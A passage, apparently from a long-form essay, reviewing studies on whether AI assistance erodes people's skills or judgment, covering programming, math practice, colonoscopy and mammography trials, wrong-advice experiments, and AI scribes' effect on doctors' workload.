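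The trade-off looks better in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Each of the 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted four errors in each program and asked the participant to find them without help. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot, and 66.9% in a program they had never seen.

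Writing the program took 24 minutes and 41 seconds alone and 14 minutes and 31 seconds with the chatbot. Looking for errors took 30 seconds longer in the chatbot's code, and people missed roughly one more error for every three programs. That tradeoff looks like relief for a hobby project, but in software that controls a medical device, one missed error could outweigh many ten-minute savings. Oertel and colleagues measured only how well people understood a particular piece of code, so the result doesn't show whether anyone became worse at programming.

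### An experiment that found little harm

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fraction task with 704 adults in Britain, using a preregistered plan. Participants did 10 practice problems and then 6 alone. Those who practiced with an AI solved 62% of the final problems, and those who practiced without it solved 65%. The difference was not significant.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 points worse with AI to about 5 points better, which includes the 6-point loss Liu and colleagues found. Maier and colleagues planned for an effect size of at least 0.30. If the true effect were 0.20, as in the second American experiment, a comparison of this size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

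The two experiments also differed in ways that could have made the harm smaller in Britain. The assistant there offered guidance first and gave the full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. Fewer than 40% of the people with the basic version ever asked, while 61% of the American AI users mainly wanted answers. The researchers think the small extra step of having to ask is a likely explanation.

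People were also told beforehand that the final test would be without AI. A similar warning led students in one of the picture-copying experiments to rely less on looking back and to remember more. The final problems also used new numbers, so nobody benefited from having seen one before. Because all these differences were present at once, it is impossible to tell which mattered.

### Telling people how much they rely on the AI

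Maier and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test two ways to discourage people from asking for full answers. The first was feedback after each practice problem, a short message about how people had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. The second was a reward in points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if people had worked it out alone or with general guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

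| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Solved alone afterward | Mental effort during practice (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 7.63 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 7.55 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% | 7.24 |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% | 7.84 |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% | 7.51 |

With the groups combined, people who got feedback solved about 66% of the final problems, and AI users who didn't get it solved about 60%. The feedback also roughly halved the odds of asking for an answer. Both effects were significant under the one-sided tests the researchers had planned. But the improvement in final scores would narrowly miss significance under the more usual two-sided test, so the result needs replication.

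The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for answers. People with and without it were about equally likely to ask for at least one answer. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those who got it. The reward made people use the assistant less overall, but it didn't significantly reduce how often they asked for full answers, and it didn't improve their scores.

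Having the AI hardly changed how hard people rated the practice, so there was little relief to weigh against any loss. The feedback group gave the lowest effort rating, significantly lower than the reward group's. In this experiment, at least, getting people to do more of the work themselves didn't make the practice feel harder.

Even so, feedback only brought AI users back to about the level of people who had never had the AI. Like the tutoring version in the school experiment, it seems to prevent harm more than it improves learning.

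### Other results without harm

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a randomized experiment from August 2026, is more favorable to AI. It found no evidence that people at any education level did worse after losing access to an assistant. Less educated people even did modestly better on the follow-up questions than similar people who had never had the assistant. Participants also found the main task less difficult with the AI. These results are close to relief without lost capacity, although the follow-up measured only short-run performance.

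*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) also found no significant overall effect on learning in two preregistered experiments. Students who asked for explanations tended to understand more, while those who asked for solutions tended to understand less. An average near zero can therefore hide gains for some students and losses for others, as it did with choice overload. In these experiments, AI widened the gap between students who already knew a lot and those who knew little, whereas in the August experiment the lasting benefit was among less educated people. The tasks and the people differed too much to say which pattern is more typical.

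### Making people plan before they delegate

Kewenig and colleagues tried a stronger intervention in October 2026. They asked 297 people in the United States to write two work documents with an AI, such as a proposal on a four-day week for city employees. For the first document, half of them had to plan before the AI would write a draft. They had to state what they wanted to say, to whom and with what result, and then choose an approach and a structure.

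An AI judge rated the planners' documents slightly higher (effect size 0.29), and human raters who scored a sample agreed. But the planners took 28 minutes instead of 16 and reported a higher mental load (4.7 against 4.0 out of 10). They also felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful, so a company that chose between the two versions by asking its staff would have picked the one that led to worse work.

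Nobody had the planning questions for the second document, but the former planners' work was still slightly better, by 0.21, and they gave the AI clearer instructions. They took no longer than the others and had about the same mental load. The extra effort seems to have taught them something about directing an AI. But everyone still had the AI, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the planners would have written better documents alone.

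Three days later, about half of the participants answered a follow-up survey. Of those who had planned, 65% could name the topic of their first document, compared with 46% of those who had used the ordinary version. The estimate of this difference is very imprecise, and the study wasn't preregistered. Still, it is striking that more than half of the second group couldn't name the topic of a document they had spent a quarter of an hour on. The study had no group that wrote unaided, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the AI.

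### When to test, and against whom

Testing people without the AI can reveal a loss that doesn't show while they are using it. In a board game described in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an AI finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for people without one. They also rated their own performance higher. In later rounds without the AI, they had no reliable advantage. Among the AI users, those who had done better with its help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31), possibly because the weakest players copied the most moves. An employer who promoted the people with the best aided scores could therefore choose those who would struggle most when the system failed.

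The result can depend on when participants are tested. The controls' lead could disappear within a week if it came only from having just practiced, or grow if working through problems leaves a more lasting memory than reading solutions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse on a later test, which favors the second possibility. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that existing studies differ in tasks, comparison groups and timing, and argues for delayed tests on new material.

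To find out how to train new claims assessors, the insurance company could randomly assign trainees to three groups. The first would use the assistant from the first day, the second would work without it, and the third would use it but enter their own decisions before seeing its recommendations. After three months, all the trainees would assess the same new claims alone, with a bonus for accuracy. They would take a second test after another month in which everyone worked without the assistant. If the first group did worse on the first test but caught up by the second, a month of unaided practice would be enough to make up for what they had missed. If they stayed behind, the company would have good reason to delay giving trainees the assistant, unless the third group had done as well as the second.

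We would learn little about Helen from that experiment, because she could already assess claims before she had the assistant. Liu and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin all studied people who were practicing or learning. An established skill may hold up better because of years of practice.

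## Doctors with AI: skill without the tool and results with it

Endoscopists examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube. Many have done this for decades, so their skill is well established. In a colonoscopy, they look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer, and usually remove any they find. Clinics can now buy AI that analyzes the video and marks possible growths.

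*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four clinics in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a randomized trial, in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the AI.

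They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. But the rate can't show how many growths a doctor missed, because nobody knows how many were there.

When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). They could find adenomas long before they had AI, so a failure to learn can't explain the drop. If the drop is real, they either lost some of that skill or no longer used it fully.

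### Different doctors or different patients?

The clinics did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The increase came mainly from Poland suspending its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the figures leave out screening, so the doctors may not have been doing more colonoscopies overall.

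The change in patients is a more serious problem, because people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. But the later group was also slightly younger, and people aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

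On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. In an earlier randomized trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20%, so with similar patients and undiminished skill, the rate should have risen to about 34%. If the doctors were as good as ever but the later patients had fewer adenomas, so that 22.4% was the most a doctor would normally find without help, a 20% improvement would give about 27%, which is close to the observed 25.3%.

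Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looks so good in randomized trials partly because the doctors working without it also use it on other days and have become worse on their own. In that case, AI in Poland made up for only part of the harm it had done. Both explanations fit the data, but comparing these clinics with Polish clinics that had no AI would help to tell them apart, since the suspension of screening affected the whole country.

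The study also had only 19 doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, whose drop was not statistically significant. The women did about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall 6-point drop. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and a few unusual results can easily produce such a pattern. The confidence interval around the overall drop is calculated as if every colonoscopy were independent evidence, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

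Even if the drop is real, it may not reflect lost capacity. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which would have been a useful check. In a reply to critics in December 2025, they called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for controlled trials.

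### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian team has since tested whether doctors perform worse after AI is taken away completely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

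The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) measuring 5 millimeters or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. The changes within each row of this table are comparable.

| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
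| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. The 95% interval for the change runs from about 5 points worse to about 2 points better, which is consistent with a moderate loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. Among the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain in the last column disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of the doctors with lower rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure.

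Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. Temporary harm would still be a problem for patients, but it would not be lost capacity, which has to last.

Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on AI much, since it didn't improve their results. The Norwegian study would also have missed a decline like Poland's if it was mostly in adenomas under 5 millimeters. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which suggests that doctors mainly found fewer of the less dangerous ones.

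*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, has a design closer to that of the Polish study. A Japanese center put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and its doctors worked both with and without it for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. This is evidence against the idea that doctors get worse while they alternate between working with and without AI.

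This evidence isn't conclusive, since three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some harm from AI. The patients in rooms with and without AI also seem to have differed, even though the researchers had matched them. According to *Reply to Henry and East*, doctors found invasive cancers in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. These cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across, and Okumura and colleagues think they were too large for AI to have made much difference to whether doctors found them.

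The Polish result is a good reason to keep testing, but the later evidence makes a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look less likely.

### A mammography trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence on how doctors perform with AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial from April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI.

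Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For examinations that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to read the images before turning on the marks.

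Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, a 44% reduction similar to the one in the interim results. This meant far fewer decisions, but the researchers didn't report how tired or uneasy the radiologists felt.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for screening by two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear.

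These detection rates depend on how many cancers screening missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted any cancers diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists had found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group. The published rates of 80.5% and 73.8% imply totals of about 420 and 355 cancers, which means about 82 more were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group and about 93 more in the other.

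The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found between screenings, a drop that was not statistically significant. Many of the extra cancers would presumably not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that AI-supported screening finds more cancer with much less reading, but weaker evidence that it spares women a later diagnosis.

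The trial measured radiologists and AI together, so it can't show how well a radiologist who has used AI for years would do without it. Her skill might have declined while the combined result improved. The Polish researchers tried to measure unaided skill, but their study can't show whether AI-supported screening is better for patients overall. A hospital deciding how to screen women next year needs a trial like the Swedish one. It would need a withdrawal test to know what would happen if the software failed or a radiologist moved to a hospital without it.

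The two questions are connected, though, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If using AI had made them worse without it, the 73.8% would be too low and the benefit of AI would look too large. Budzyń and colleagues raise this objection to colonoscopy trials. The Swedish team could check whether detection in the group without AI fell over the 20 months. But with only 262 cancers to divide between early and late, they could easily miss a drop as large as the Polish one, which was about a fifth.

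### How often the tool is missing or wrong

The earlier break-even example depends on an assessor doing better with an assistant than she did before she had one. The Polish figures don't clearly support even that, because doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than before it arrived, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Taken at face value, the figures mean these clinics would have been better off without AI even if it never failed.

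Randomized trials are more favorable. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8 points with AI and lose 6 without it, their overall detection rate rises unless AI is unavailable for more than about 57% of colonoscopies. But if the unaided doctors in those trials had already lost 6 points, AI would put doctors only 2 points above where they started, and that threshold would fall to 25%. A doctor who spends two days a week at a hospital without AI lacks it 40% of the time, so AI would do her patients more good than harm only if the unaided doctors in the trials had not already lost those points.

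Ordinary failures are much rarer than that. In the Swedish trial, the software failed to process 342 of 53,052 examinations, or about 0.6%, and those women got the usual reading. Even if the radiologists had lost all ability to read a mammogram alone, failures this rare would have lowered detection by about half a percentage point, compared with the gain of 6.7 points.

Doctors could also lose AI suddenly in a cyberattack, as computer scientist Catherine Menon warned in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions. A screening program could postpone mammograms for a few weeks, but a patient with bleeding may need a colonoscopy sooner.

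An AI that is running but wrong is probably a more common danger. Under the Swedish procedure, only one radiologist reads a mammogram with a low score, so if the AI has missed a cancer, only that radiologist can catch it. The trial's detection rate already includes such misses, but it doesn't show whether radiologists will be as good at catching them after ten years of seeing low scores turn out to be right.

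Patients suffer most of the harm from a missed growth. A patient may not know whether the AI was on, and if she develops cancer years later, her doctor may never hear about it. The hospital spends less on reading, and the doctor has an easier day. Both could honestly report that the tool had helped them, but their reports would leave out the harm to the patient.

### Practicing without AI

To protect doctors' skills, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periodic "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation, and separate checks of performance with and without AI. Their letter shares the Polish study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They don't think doctors need to keep every skill. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for growths may take more care to expose the whole bowel wall,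 which they call skill reallocation. This is Whitehead's argument about saving thought for what matters, applied to colonoscopy. It is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors used their attention that way.

Nobody has shown that such practice works. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying, but this doesn't show how much scheduled practice would prevent the decline.

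The colonoscopy studies offer indirect and conflicting evidence on whether regular unaided work preserves skill. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, far more than any refresher program would require. If their skill really declined, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, but showed no decline. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unaided work, then have them all work without AI for several weeks.

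If AI helps doctors detect more, patients lose that benefit when doctors practice without it. Suppose AI adds 8 points to detection, and regular practice without it prevents a 6-point loss that matters only when the AI is unavailable. If it is unavailable for 1% of colonoscopies, practice improves overall detection only if it takes up less than 0.75% of them, or about two working days a year. If AI adds only 2 points, the limit rises to 3%, or seven or eight days. More practice would be worthwhile if unaided skill also helped doctors notice the AI's mistakes.

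Recorded colonoscopies would avoid this problem. Doctors could mark the growths they saw in videos where experts had already identified them. Because everyone would see the same videos, a change in patients couldn't affect the scores. This would test how well doctors spot a growth on the screen, though not how well they handle the camera.

In mammography, doctors can practice on every case without withholding AI from anyone. The Swedish radiologists already read the images before turning on the marks. A hospital could also hide the risk score until the radiologist has recorded her own decision. This would build a continuous record of her judgment. The record might understate her skill, because she would know the AI was about to check her work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

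## When the AI is wrong: do users still judge its advice?

The Swedish radiologists almost never had to work without the AI, because it rarely failed. Most people who use an assistant will likewise have it nearly all the time, so noticing when it is wrong may matter more in daily use than being able to work without it. Researchers measure this with wrong-advice tests, in which some of the AI's answers are deliberately wrong.

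### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

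In the first of three preregistered experiments, 121 people solved the problems alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on the same page. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. Those with access ignored it on almost half of the problems.

People without the AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong, counting the problems on which they never asked for advice. If they solved 45.8% of the problems they didn't ask about, the same rate as people working alone, they must have solved about 92% of the problems on which they got right advice and about 19% of those on which they got wrong advice.

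Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across their three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and the researchers count all of these cases as surrender. That probably overstates surrender, because the AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of by themselves. The count doesn't separate people who would have said 10 cents anyway from people who would have said 5 without the AI. A more informative comparison is between the 19% of problems people got right after consulting the AI when it was wrong and the 45.8% they solved alone. By that estimate, wrong advice still made people miss about six in ten of the problems they would otherwise have got right.

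Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Some of that increase was justified, since people with the AI solved about 51% of the problems overall, compared with 45.8% for people without it. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and it didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong advice. This resembles how people who had searched the internet overrated their own knowledge.

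A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without AI, their solve rate was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among those with the time limit who used the AI at least twice, the solve rate was 71.3% when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Compared with people who had unlimited time, they seem to have gained more from right advice and lost less from wrong advice, because they would have missed more problems anyway. This comparison is rough because people chose how much to use the AI.

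### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, 450 people could use the AI on all but one problem. Some of them got 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery per correct answer, and learned right after each problem whether they had solved it.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved, AI right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
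| Solved, AI wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved, no AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they had a 20-cent incentive to be careful and could see their mistakes. At least part of the failure in the first experiment was therefore due to a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability.

But payment and feedback also helped people when they had no AI. Without payment and feedback, wrong advice left people 12 percentage points below their unaided level, and with them, 19 points below. The unaided figures come from one problem per person, so the difference between these gaps could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, compared with working alone.

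Because the same people got both, the experiment can't separate the effect of wanting to be right from the effect of finding out the AI makes mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied only the feedback. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice from an AI on five of them. The researchers had told the AI to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, even a false one, so it was probably harder to resist than an ordinary assistant that happens to be wrong.

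In the largest of the experiments with students (420 participants), the AI was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95% confident in. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line recommendation. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

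| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line recommendation, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line recommendation, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students trusted an AI that had been wrong every time about as much as one that had been right every time (38% versus 48%, not a statistically significant difference). Yet when the AI disagreed with them in the first four conversations, these students came around to 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. They often resisted a bad argument, but this didn't make them more suspicious of the next one.

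The instructions had already warned students that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically, so a warning evidently doesn't replace feedback. Helen gets little feedback at work. If she approves a forged claim, she may never find out, and when a customer disputes a decision months later, she may not remember what the assistant recommended. Her company could recheck a random sample of her decisions each week and tell her which of the assistant's recommendations had been wrong.

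### Saying "I don't know"

A person who can't judge an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still decline when they have an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

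In one experiment, people who could ask an AI declined to answer 3% of the time, compared with 44% for people without AI. In later experiments with different participants, accuracy among people with no money at stake was 9.2% with AI and 27.5% without it. People without AI in these later experiments declined to answer 17% to 35% of the time, less often than in the earlier one.

The researchers wanted the AI to fail, so they asked about small visual details that people rarely write about online, which a model trained mostly on text would be likely to make up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong, and in four of the five experiments participants saw its recorded answers. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People using one of those models might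 well have done better than people working alone. The 9.2% therefore doesn't show how accurate people are when they use AI in everyday life, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate that.

One of the later experiments, with 843 people, also tested payment without feedback. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. A reminder of these rules appeared with every question.

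| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment led people to ask the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and to get more answers right. But the improvement was small. Under the payment rules, people with AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it. Feedback made a much larger difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but small payments may do little for people who can't find out that the advice is bad.

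The fall in "I don't know" answers could reflect sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't because the advice was usually wrong. The participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong. People look things up so that they can answer questions they couldn't answer before, and participants lost nothing by answering wrongly unless money was at stake.

The fall of about two-thirds in the share of right answers is more worrying, because many people must have dropped an answer they would have got right. If they had used the AI only when they had no idea, bad advice would have turned "I don't know" into wrong answers and left the right ones alone. People also felt surer of themselves with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average with no money at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

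The effect occurs even when people don't ask for advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as it does on many search pages. Without payment, people who saw the AI's answer declined to respond 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice.

### When accepting advice is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and following a source that is nearly always right is often sensible even though it will sometimes mislead you. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their results can be used to estimate how good an AI has to be before people are better off having it. Suppose it is right on a share *p* of the problems, and people treat its advice as they did in the first experiment. They will then solve

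71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

percent of the problems. This equals the 45.8% that people solved alone when *p* is about 0.36. An AI that was wrong on more than half of these problems could therefore still have raised people's scores, and one that was right 95% of the time would have raised them to about 69%. The problems were unusually hard for people, though. Ruth, who gets 80% of claims right by herself, would need a much better assistant before it paid to follow it so readily.

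The same mistake can also be reasonable for one person and unreasonable for another. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but two of those answers were wrong. Students who got feedback and whose AI had been right all four times had good reason to think that it knew better than they did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, adds one success and one failure to a record before working out the success rate. By this rule, the AI had a five in six chance of being right on the next question, and the student had a one in two chance. The 67% who followed the AI gave up a right answer, but their reasoning is hard to fault. If the AI had been wrong all four times, its chance was one in six, so the 21% who still followed it are much harder to defend. A test that only counts how often people accept wrong advice would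 treat both groups as having failed in the same way.

Checking also takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how common errors are. Suppose Helen takes ten minutes to check a recommendation and catches three-quarters of the errors. If the assistant is wrong half the time, as in many of these experiments, she catches an error for every 27 minutes of checking. If it is wrong on 2% of claims, she catches one about every 11 hours. Skipping the check would be careless in the first case. In the second, it might be the right decision for a small claim, though catching an error in a claim on a burned-down factory could still be worth 11 hours.

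A test in which the AI is often wrong therefore makes reliance look more harmful than it would be with a better assistant, but it may also make users look more alert than they are. When given feedback, students were about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI that had always been right as from one that had always been wrong. As assistants improve, users may become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

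To find out how Helen does at work, her company would have to plant wrong recommendations about as rarely as real ones occur, and stop any resulting decision before it reached a customer. At 2%, she would see only 20 planted errors in 1,000 claims, so the company would need to test many assessors or wait a long time. It should also have other assessors judge the same claims without any recommendation. Otherwise, it would attribute to the assistant mistakes that people would have made anyway, which is also a flaw in the measure of cognitive surrender. If Helen missed most of the planted errors, the company could tell her that some recommendations in the next batch were wrong and offer a bonus for finding them. If she then found most of them, she could still judge claims but had not been using that ability.

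None of the experiments in this section can show lost capacity, because each of them lasted only a single session.

### What users say about their own judgment

It is much easier to ask people whether they check an AI's work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who used it at work at least once a week. They reported thinking critically in 555 of these examples, or 59%. The odds that someone reported thinking critically were about half as high for each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, in the AI's ability to do the task, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability.

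This is consistent with the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong advice. But the survey can't show that anyone's confidence was misplaced. People may have checked less on tasks the AI was good at, and one of them said ChatGPT could easily make a passage sound professional. The survey also can't show whether checking worked, because someone who looked over an answer and missed the error would report critical thinking just like someone who found it.

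The survey is more useful for learning why people don't check the AI's answers. One sales worker had a daily quota and no time to think about the results. Someone who wrote marketing copy left the checking to colleagues, which is reasonable if the colleagues do it. Others didn't know enough about the subject to judge the answer. A bonus for accuracy might persuade the sales worker to slow down, but it wouldn't help someone who can't tell a good legal letter from a bad one.

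People's beliefs about how much time AI saves aren't very reliable either. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 401 people predicted how long short tasks would take, and 836 did the tasks, alone or with GPT-4o. The 24 tasks included naming ten Olympic medalists and summarizing an article. People expected AI to save them more than a minute per task on average, but those who used it took about as long overall as those who didn't. AI users were 26 seconds faster on the harder tasks and no faster on the easy ones. On one logic problem, people expected to save more than two minutes, but those with AI took almost two minutes longer, partly because its explanations were long and hard to follow.

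Predictions for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds on average, so people weren't generally bad at estimating time. They also found the tasks 0.6 points less effortful with AI on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. This is plausible, but the study compared predictions with actual times, largely from different people. The researchers didn't ask those who had just used the AI how long the task had seemed to take, so the study doesn't show that AI makes work feel faster than it is. All the tasks could also be finished in under five minutes, and AI may save far more time on longer ones.

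Lower effort reduces decision burden even if a task takes just as long. But it matters whether an employer thinks the assistant is saving effort or time. If Helen says the assistant saves her an hour a day, her manager should check the times recorded in her files before giving her another hour's work.

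## Two weeks without ChatGPT

People in the laboratory found short tasks a little less effortful with AI. An assistant may not make their jobs less stressful, though, because they could take on more or harder tasks if each takes less effort. Researchers have to follow people at work to find out.

### Does AI make work less stressful?

Some of the best evidence comes from AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. The table compares each scribe group with the doctors who had none, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

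| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, from 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, from 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

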